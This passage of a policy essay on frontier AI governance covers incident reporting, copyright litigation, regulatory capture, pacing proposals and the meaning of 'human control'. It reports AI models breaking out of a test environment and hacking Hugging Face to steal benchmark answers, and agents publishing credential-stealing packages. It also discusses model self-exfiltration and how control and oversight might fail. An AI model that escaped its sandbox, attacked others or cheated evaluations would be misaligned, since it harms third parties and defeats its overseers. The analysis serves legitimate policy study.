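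A more serious test came that July, when two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines*, quoted several experts who thought the models had reached OpenAI's "critical" level. Under its framework, OpenAI will "halt further development" at that level until it has "specified" adequate safeguards and security standards. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the definition covered the models but saw room for dispute. The definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels," and the ones the models exploited might not have been severe enough. The word "specified" is also open to dispute, since a company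 can specify a safeguard before building it.

OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models had met the definition. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a different model, Astra, might meet the definition. The company paused some of its internal work on Astra. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also began rewriting the framework. The rewrite can't settle what the old wording required in July, though there are good reasons to revise a policy after an accident, and the EU code requires companies to reassess theirs after some serious incidents.

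A California court may consider OpenAI's conduct. In November the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company for allegedly misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The state also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports. Public nuisance is a very old and general legal idea, roughly an unreasonable interference with the public's rights, and a company cannot narrow it by editing its own safety framework.

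### What counts as a serious incident?

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office. According to DLA Piper (2025), these are incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies have complained that many of these terms are vague or undefined.

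The Hugging Face breach fits the definition badly. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* attributes this to legislators writing the definition for AI systems with particular uses and not adapting it when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. On a narrow reading, OpenAI had nothing to report, because nobody was hurt in the breach, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects.

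The Commission reads the rule more broadly. In its guidelines, it counts serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. Under the code, signatories have five days to make a first report of such a breach, and they are to interpret their commitments "in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks." A regulator can hardly assess the risk of models that hack other companies if nobody has to report those hacks. Neither text binds a court, but the Commission is the only enforcer of these rules, so its reading counts for more than an expert group's manual.

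Accepting the Commission's view still leaves several questions. A "breach related to the model" might mean only an attack on the model, though the guidelines' example of a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment suggests that the model can be the attacker. It is also unclear what counts as "serious." About 1,200 agents were involved in the Hugging Face incident and roughly 700 joined the attack, which most people would call serious, but a smaller intrusion might not qualify. Another question is whether the AI Act covers the internal model that did most of the hacking, since the Act mainly covers models on the EU market and OpenAI never intended to release this one. LawAI thinks the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale on July 9, brought the whole incident within the law.

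OpenAI did report the breach to the AI Office. But according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), Hugging Face had announced it on July 16, five days before OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. The report is therefore weak evidence of how a company would treat an incident that nobody else had noticed. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report an earlier incident in May, when its agents flooded the code package registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

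OpenAI may have had a good reason for treating the cases differently, but a decision not to report reflects an interpretation of the rules that the regulator usually can't see. If developers settle on a narrow reading, the AI Office will get fewer reports and may conclude that there are fewer incidents. That reading would be fairly easy to reverse, however, because the Commission can amend its guidelines and developers could adopt a new reporting threshold without retraining their models.

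California's definition is narrower. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and deception by a model only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk." LawAI argues that developers cannot confidently judge whether deception meets that standard. The duty also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it is not publicly known whether OpenAI's internal model exceeded that threshold. After the Hugging Face breach, California's governor issued an executive order for officials to recommend a new definition. LawAI suggests listing events that anyone can observe, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, whether or not they cause harm.

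### Copy first, argue later

US copyright law allows some copying without permission if it is "fair use." Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the work. These factors don't make it clear whether a developer may copy seven million books to train a model, and most developers didn't wait for a clear answer.

Google had already used the same approach successfully. It began scanning library books in 2004 without asking most of their authors, and in 2015 an appeals court held that its searchable database was fair use. AI developers had that precedent, but a program that can write a novel threatens novelists more than a search engine that shows a few lines of one.

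In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware, Stephanos Bibas, ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to train a competing research tool. Ross appealed. The tool did not generate text, so the ruling's relevance to chatbots was debatable. That June, two California judges ruled on chatbots and similar models within days of each other.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use and compared it to teaching schoolchildren to write. But he held that it was not fair use for Anthropic to download more than seven million pirated books to build a permanent library. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta only because the plaintiffs had presented the wrong arguments and too little evidence. He rejected Alsup's comparison because a model can help people produce countless competing works, and he thought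 that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances.

Little evidence suggests that the judges gave way because so many people already used these models. Alsup based his reasoning on how training transforms the books. Chhabria rejected as "ridiculous" the claim that a ruling against the companies would stop the technology. He reasoned that if the books were as valuable as the companies claimed, the companies would find a way to pay for them.

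The scale of the copying did affect the size of the settlement. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per book, to settle claims over about 482,000 pirated books. The law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work when the infringement is willful, so a jury could in theory have awarded between about $360 million and $72 billion. Even a small chance of losing badly is enough to make a company settle when it has copied half a million books, while a company that copied one could afford to test its legal argument in court.

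The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not to withdraw or retrain any model. As with the European data protection rules on AI training, a developer could keep its models after paying for how it had obtained the data.

Some music companies have obtained licensing deals as well as money. Universal Music's October 2025 settlement with the AI music service Udio included licenses for future products, as did Warner Music's settlements with Udio and its rival Suno the following month. These deals may matter in later cases. Bibas counted harm to a potential market for training data against Ross, while Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost license fees for training. The more often developers pay for such licenses, the harder it will be to argue that no such market exists, which would weaken the reading of fair use that their early copying supported.

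The meaning of fair use therefore remains disputed. Trial judges' rulings do not bind other trial judges, and in May 2026 *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms* (Jamison and Chelle, 2026) still listed the *New York Times* case against OpenAI and a group of artists' case against Stability AI as open.

### First in the market, first in politics

Developers can also try to change the rules themselves. In *Regulating AI* (2025), the political economist Steven Callander describes regulation as a race. In his account, the government learns about a technology's harms mainly by watching people use it, so it has to let the industry grow. But growth also gives the industry money, employees who vote, and a sympathetic public. By the time officials know which rule they want, the industry may be able to block it.

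Callander adds that "first movers in the market are also first movers in politics." They can lobby for standards that suit their own technology and burden rivals who use a different approach. Newer companies know this, so they copy the leaders' methods. As a result, the first approach may survive even if a better one was available.

Callander doesn't test this theory on AI, but some recent events fit it. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, warning that smaller companies could not afford to comply. A year later it asked California to make the law stricter by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing. By then OpenAI was building such monitoring itself, with a computing overhead that Constantin puts at about 20 percent. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, the head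 of an AI control company, who said the change could create a "moat" against smaller competitors. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary. SB 53's revenue threshold would spare most start-ups for now, so the change would mainly hinder competitors that were already large.

Other events fit less well, because the leading companies often disagree. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI opposed it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the EU code, but Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta and OpenAI's president have funded political groups that favor light regulation, and Anthropic has funded one that wants stronger rules. Callander would welcome this disagreement, since a divided industry is less able to overpower the government, and companies that lobby against each other have reason to reveal what they privately know about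 the technology.

Market leaders can also lose, as Anthropic did in a recent appeals court decision analyzed on LawAI's site. The court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The statute covers anyone who may "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, and the majority used a dictionary to read "manipulate" as including ordinary skillful control. Anthropic's openly stated limits on military use therefore counted as manipulation, even though the judges did not doubt its good intentions. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

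Congress is now deciding how much of the companies' approach to keep. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have licensed outside organizations to assess whether the largest developers' frameworks are adequate. SB 53 does not require anyone to make that assessment. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill would also require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and that three of the four triggers for a report do not require actual harm. Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's sponsor, has since revised it.

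*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares Trahan's revised bill with two others. None of the three is law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so the companies' own frameworks would probably still set many of the standards they follow. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harm their models cause.

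Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026), safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite that part.

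The draft supports Callander's concern more clearly than OpenAI's request to California does. A company that regulators would oversee had proposed who could evaluate it and what the government would have to prove to stop it. The word "imminent" would especially help a developer, because experts rarely agree on how soon a model might cause a catastrophe. But companies routinely propose legislation, and this proposal became public early enough for critics to attack it. The draft would be better evidence of capture if Congress had passed it.

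### The case for letting companies go first

Regulators could not have written most of these rules in 2023 without the companies' help. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, because the risks are poorly understood and regulators have limited expertise and access to information. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) similarly argues that only the developer can take the lead on tasks such as making a model resistant to misuse. The leading firms' methods are likely to become a benchmark for everyone else.

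Anthropic's trouble with its thresholds shows what early practice can teach. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. If a legislature had written those quick tests into law, it would have had the same problem and been slower to fix it.

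Companies have also done things that no law required. Anthropic activated stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025, months before California passed SB 53. Its new policy promises regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. Williams and Freund were at first unhappy about losing the pause commitment but came to see these reports as valuable. They thought it better for the company to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise it would not follow. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports.

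Schuett and colleagues' own proposal limits the argument from expertise. They assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, so they want regulators and third parties to watch closely how companies apply broad principles. A company can know more about its model than anyone else and still be a poor judge of whether it has kept its commitments. Outside review of Anthropic's reports is mandatory only in narrow circumstances. In California, a developer reporting an incident must give the date, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain" description. SB 53 gives the state's emergency office no power to order a technical investigation.

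## When should the rules for frontier AI be clarified?

Letting companies go first gives regulators time to learn, but meanwhile the companies build products and research programs around their own readings of the rules. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is young, a government could change its course cheaply but knows too little to tell which changes are needed. By the time the effects are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. To show how hard early prediction is, Collingridge cited an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

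Collingridge advised governments to assume that early decisions will often be wrong, and to prefer decisions they can easily correct. So when a government makes a rule may matter less than how easily it can change the rule later.

### A comparison with invented numbers

A small sum shows what people disagree about when they disagree about timing. The numbers are only for illustration and come from no study.

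If a government clarifies a rule now, there is a chance p that it draws the rule badly, and that mistake would cost M. If it waits, there is a chance q that a reading it does not want becomes entrenched, and reversing that reading would cost E. Waiting may also allow some harm in the meantime, H. Acting now is cheaper when

p × M < q × E + H

Suppose p is 0.4, M is 50, q is 0.3, E is 100 and H is 0. The expected loss is 0.4 × 50 = 20 from acting and 0.3 × 100 = 30 from waiting, so the government should act. But suppose several governments have already objected on the record to the unwanted reading. Nobody can then claim that they consented by staying silent, and companies that know the reading may not last will build less on it. If the objections cut q to 0.1, the expected loss from waiting falls to 10, and waiting becomes the better choice.

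If the other numbers stay the same, the answer reverses at q = 0.2. Two officials who agree on everything else could therefore give opposite advice because one puts q at 0.15 and the other at 0.25, and nobody can estimate q that precisely.

The formula understates the loss from waiting, because a government that waits can still write a bad rule later. If the chance of a later error is 0.2 and the mistake still causes a loss of 50, waiting adds 10 to the expected loss. In the version with objections, both options then have an expected loss of 20. The formula also understates the loss from acting, since some people will break or evade even a clear rule.

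The calculation also adds up losses that fall on different people. A company bears much of M when a rule wrongly blocks its product, while the public bears most of H, so both can calculate honestly and get different answers. If an unwanted reading could lead to an irreversible catastrophe, no figure for E makes sense, and the result depends on whichever figure the author picked.

The most serious omission is the pace of AI progress. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as far slower than AI. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

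Suppose regulators need a year of study to cut their chance of error from 0.4 to 0.2. If the industry changes slowly, q might reach only 0.1 in that year, and the total loss from waiting is 20. If companies reorganize around a new practice within months, q might reach 0.5, and the loss is 60. But fast progress also makes early rules more likely to be wrong, because a definition written in January may describe models that nobody uses by December. If that raises p to 0.8, the loss from acting early is 40. Regulators may also spend the year learning mostly about old models, in which case their chance of error hardly falls. Fast change is therefore a reason to act early with a rule that an agency can amend quickly, rather than wait a long time or pass a detailed statute that only a legislature can change.

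### The case for acting early, and three alternatives

Early work on a rule can be useful even if nobody adopts it yet. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) discusses "pacing," the current word for deliberately controlling the speed of AI development. Leicht complains that no one knows what pacing would involve, so opponents attack things that supporters don't want, and supporters promise benefits that may never arrive. Leicht expects governments to try pacing soon anyway, and to choose a flawed mechanism if nobody has worked out the mechanisms by then.

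Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) presents an economic model of an AI lab that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. Gan tested simple rules that keep these shares constant. The results suggest that committing to one of these rules before the safety technology is known has little downside, unless safety work also makes models more capable. This finding holds only inside the model. Gan's estimates of the danger depend heavily on the initial risk of catastrophe the reader assumes. If that risk is 75 percent, one policy cuts it to 51 percent, and if it is 25 percent, the same policy cuts it to 14 percent.

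Anthropic's experience is the strongest argument against writing detailed rules now. The company knew more about its models than any legislature did, yet its capability thresholds proved too ambiguous within three years. This is a good reason to keep test scores out of statutes, but a weaker reason to delay rules on reporting, record-keeping and access for outside experts, because those rules can work before people agree on how to interpret test scores.

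Other people would leave the details to courts, which decide real cases with the evidence in front of them. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), a new car's wooden wheel had collapsed and injured the owner. Buick had sold the car to a dealer and argued that it owed no duty of care to a customer it had never dealt with. New York's highest court disagreed. Earlier judges had made an exception for products such as poison, and the court extended it to anything that careless manufacture would make dangerous, without needing a statute about cars. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, takes a similar view of new technology generally. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* quotes him warning policymakers against treating each new technology as "a first-of-its-kind policy problem."

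But a court needs an injured person who can sue, and Americans had been buying cars for about twenty years before the *MacPherson* decision. Meta used its contract reading of European privacy law for five years before having to abandon it. Companies can also settle the cases they expect to lose, as Anthropic did over pirated books, which leaves the next judge without a precedent. Courts are especially ill-suited to dealing with what happens inside a lab. If a company lets its models take over most of its research, no outsider has a loss to sue over until something goes wrong.

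Many diplomats doubt that states will agree on rules until something goes wrong, and the response to the Chernobyl disaster supports their view. The reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days. Governments usually take much longer to negotiate a treaty, but five months after the explosion they adopted a convention that requires states to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries.

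But the negotiators could start from guidelines on reporting such accidents that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in 1985. The guidelines were not binding, and might have remained so without the disaster. So even people who expect agreement only after a crisis have a reason to draft rules early.

A frightening incident may also fail to produce a rule. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs a British parliamentary committee on science and technology, wrote to the government on September 4 to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three months later, Britain still planned to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). People who expect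 action only after a crisis can reply that this breach was too small because it hurt nobody, but that doesn't tell us how large a disaster would be enough, or whether the world could recover from it.

Non-binding steps avoid the wait, since a company or government can try a rule and drop it if it works badly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that good voluntary practices spread through competition for staff. Amodei tells new recruits to inform the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, Amodei writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of the company's own influence, though eleven companies did copy Anthropic's safety framework.

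The freedom to drop a rule is also a problem, because a company can abandon its commitments, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. A non-binding text can also spread a permissive reading as easily as a strict one. In September 2026, ministers from the G20, a group of major economies, backed the US-led Carolina Principles, which discourage governments from creating new AI regulators. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that every member supported the framework, including China and Russia. Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, told the attendees to regulate "practical and actual harm" and leave hypothetical harm alone. If governments follow that advice, they won't count H until it appears.

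These approaches work better together than their supporters sometimes admit. The Chernobyl convention began as non-binding guidance, which governments made binding after the explosion. If experts had started writing only then, the convention would probably have taken longer or been worse.

### What each tool changes

Governments have several ways to influence the numbers in the sum without settling the whole question.

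| Tool | Main effect | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Broad prohibition | Lowers q, because a new system has fewer ways around it | Raises M, because a mistake blocks more |
| Expiry or review clause | Lowers M, because a bad rule ends or comes up for repair | Raises q if a good rule lapses |
| Published legal position | Lowers q for rival readings | Makes it costly for the author to change its mind |
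| Early protest | Lowers q, because silence no longer looks like consent | Leaves p and M as they were |
| Disclosure of legal memos | Lowers q, because others can object before officials have relied on a memo for years | Lets the memo count as evidence of what the law is |
| Official guidance | Lowers M and E, because an agency can amend it quickly | Raises q if the agency copies industry habits |
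| Expert manual | Lowers p, because specialists work through hard cases first | Raises q if the experts' reading becomes the obvious one to adopt |

Early protest is the easiest of these options for a government that does not yet know what it wants. The government can reject an interpretation without offering its own, and even a small foreign ministry can do that in a letter. Publishing a position takes more work but gives other governments something to copy. Canfil's experiment suggests that broad wording restrains a first mover's own lawyers, so a broad prohibition may be worth the risk of a larger mistake if it has a review date.

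Expiry clauses have a mixed record, though they seem to answer Collingridge's dilemma directly. In 2004 the US Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from issuing most safety rules for passengers on private spacecraft. The ban was meant to last eight years while the industry gained experience, but Congress repeatedly extended it. The 2015 statute that lets Americans own space resources also extended the ban to 2023, and a 2024 law extended it to 2028, more than 23 years after it began.

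An expiry date forces legislators to vote on a temporary arrangement, but by then the industry is used to it and can lobby to keep it. The rule that applies by default after expiry matters more than the date. If that rule is strict, the companies that want a looser one have to justify the change, and they hold most of the evidence.

### When should AI-run AI development trigger outside review?

AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI valued the work its research agents did in September 2026 at about twice its human researchers' pay, excluding stock. California receives summaries of developers' internal risk assessments, but no American law requires an outside reviewer to go into a lab when a model starts doing the research.

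On November 30, Amodei proposed a federal law for frontier AI. Parekh (2026) lists its five parts in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Companies at or near the frontier would assess the risks each time they start training a new model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee. The fourth part, a "speed limit", would require a company to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait. The fifth part would set capability thresholds and block the training or use of models that crossed them without matching gains in safety and security.

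Anthropic has itself adopted a shorter waiting period. It waits 14 days after training a model before using it for capability research, whereas the proposed law would require 60 or 90 days. The company has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and may extend it.

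The wording already leaves room for dispute. The 60- to 90-day legal wait would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities," but a company could improve its models in ten small steps, none of them significant. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. But Lifland generously assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. The delay would be shorter if companies could exempt the small steps.

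The two versions also differ on what a company may do during the wait. Anthropic promises not to use the new model for research "aimed at improving" future models' capabilities, which is a test of purpose. The proposed law would bar the company from using the model "to enhance" them, which a lawyer could read as a test of effect. Suppose Anthropic spends the first week using the new model to repair security holes in its training software, and this also makes the software 10 percent faster. The purpose test allows this, but the effect test might not. Safety work that also improves capabilities is the exception in Gan's model as well, so the drafters should settle how to treat it before they argue over how many days the wait should last.

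Most of the criticism is that the plan does too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants the race to stop altogether, supposes that six more generations of models would take Anthropic past the point where it could keep control. At 14 days per generation, Häggström calculates 84 extra days. Lifland's view of the 14 days is more favorable. They might delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if Anthropic kept to them throughout. In the same model, postponing one training run by six weeks gains only two or three days, since research continues in the meantime.

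*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of computing power that a company spends on making models more capable, after auditors verify how each company uses its computers. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would gain about a year. A forum post, elifland and romeo's *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), rates caps as similar to or slightly better than waiting periods, and would ideally use both. A cap avoids having to decide whether a model is "significantly" better, but it still requires distinguishing capability research from everything else. These estimates all come from people at the AI Futures Project, so they are not independent checks on one another.

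Reviewers may also not know what to look for. Some supporters of pacing want companies to present a "safety case," an argument that a model will not cause harm or escape control, and to halt if outside auditors reject it. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Under commercial pressure, the auditors might approve risky work on weak arguments, and the company would then carry on as before with official approval.

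Opponents of regulation also object. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already responded to Amodei's September essay by asking whether the industry should police itself at all. Others doubt the danger. In June, Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quoted Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, who called recursive self-improvement (AI models building better AI models) a "hype train." If Riedl is right, H is close to zero, though METR's later finding makes his view harder to believe.

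A slower America might also lose ground to China. M. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the American advantage rests less on a few months of research than on having about nine times as much computing power for AI. That makes a delay of two or three months look tolerable. The argument is less reassuring about the many years that Lifland thinks safety would take, which is why Lifland wants an agreement with China.

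For a short wait, M is fairly small. If a 90-day delay is a mistake, a company loses 90 days of head start with one model, and its competitors would lose the same. E is growing, because a lab that has handed most of its research to AI agents would have to hire and retrain people to take it back. And q is high, because Anthropic's 14 days is the only waiting period that any frontier company has announced. SB 53 points developers to industry best practices, so a second company that adopts 14 days could start to call it the standard, although the person who introduced it recommends at least four times as long. A regulator could prevent that with little effort by stating now that it does not regard 14 days as sufficient.

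Westover's objection is mainly about who decides whether a model is safe. A legislature could still decide when outsiders get to look. The easiest trigger to check is the first day a company uses a new model for its own research, because that date appears in the company's logs. From that day, evaluators could have access to the model and the records of what it did, whether or not anyone thought it significantly better. A longer wait could then depend on what they found, and the legislature could review the rule after a year. Regulators would have fewer ways to get such a rule badly wrong, because it would require access without requiring them to judge whether the model is safe.

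### What would "human control" require in the Manchester Compact?

On the day Amodei published the proposal, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Britain will lead the G20 in 2027 and wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact." *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

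Nobody will object to human control in general, so the dispute will be over what counts as control. Suppose a lab's AI agents run 300 experiments overnight, pick the most promising result and start training a new model at four in the morning. A researcher arrives at nine, reads a one-page summary written by the agents and could cancel the run. If control means being able to stop the run, the lab has it. If control also requires that people can tell when something is going wrong, the lab has it only if the summary would reveal a problem.

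No lab has control of AI if control means that AI does what people want. The AI Security Institute (2026), the British government body that tests frontier models, wrote to Burnham the day before the speech. Faisal quotes its letter as reporting "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. Burnham's first guardrail appears to require all of this at once. A strict reading would rule out every frontier model now in use. Governments are unlikely to accept that, and they may settle for the stop button because it is the only version of control that companies can already provide. Negotiators on autonomous weapons have had the same trouble with this phrase.

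The Compact will also have to compete with the Carolina Principles, which every G20 member has already backed. The two texts are compatible, because a government could let independent experts check AI developers without creating a new regulator. It could use a body like the AI Security Institute, which has no power to block a model. Washington could therefore sign the Compact and argue that existing arrangements satisfy it. If no other member objected at the time, that interpretation would become the easiest for everyone to follow.

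Britain can be more specific, because the Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. These could serve as both an expert manual and official guidance. For the overnight lab, a useful standard would specify who can halt the run, set a maximum time for doing so, and require records that the agents cannot edit. It could also require drills in which an evaluator plants a fault to see whether the staff notice before nine. Some details will turn out to be wrong, but the Institute can revise a technical standard much faster than twenty governments can reopen a declaration.

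Britain wants the international agreement, the Compact, in place before it passes its own law. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests the opposite order for the United States, with domestic rules first and then an international agreement that expands on them. A British law would bind few frontier developers, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and applying the law there would give other governments a worked example of human control to accept or reject. Waiting for the Compact avoids writing a law that Britain might have to change a year later, but it also means British negotiators will be asking other countries to adopt a standard that no company in Britain is yet legally required to meet.
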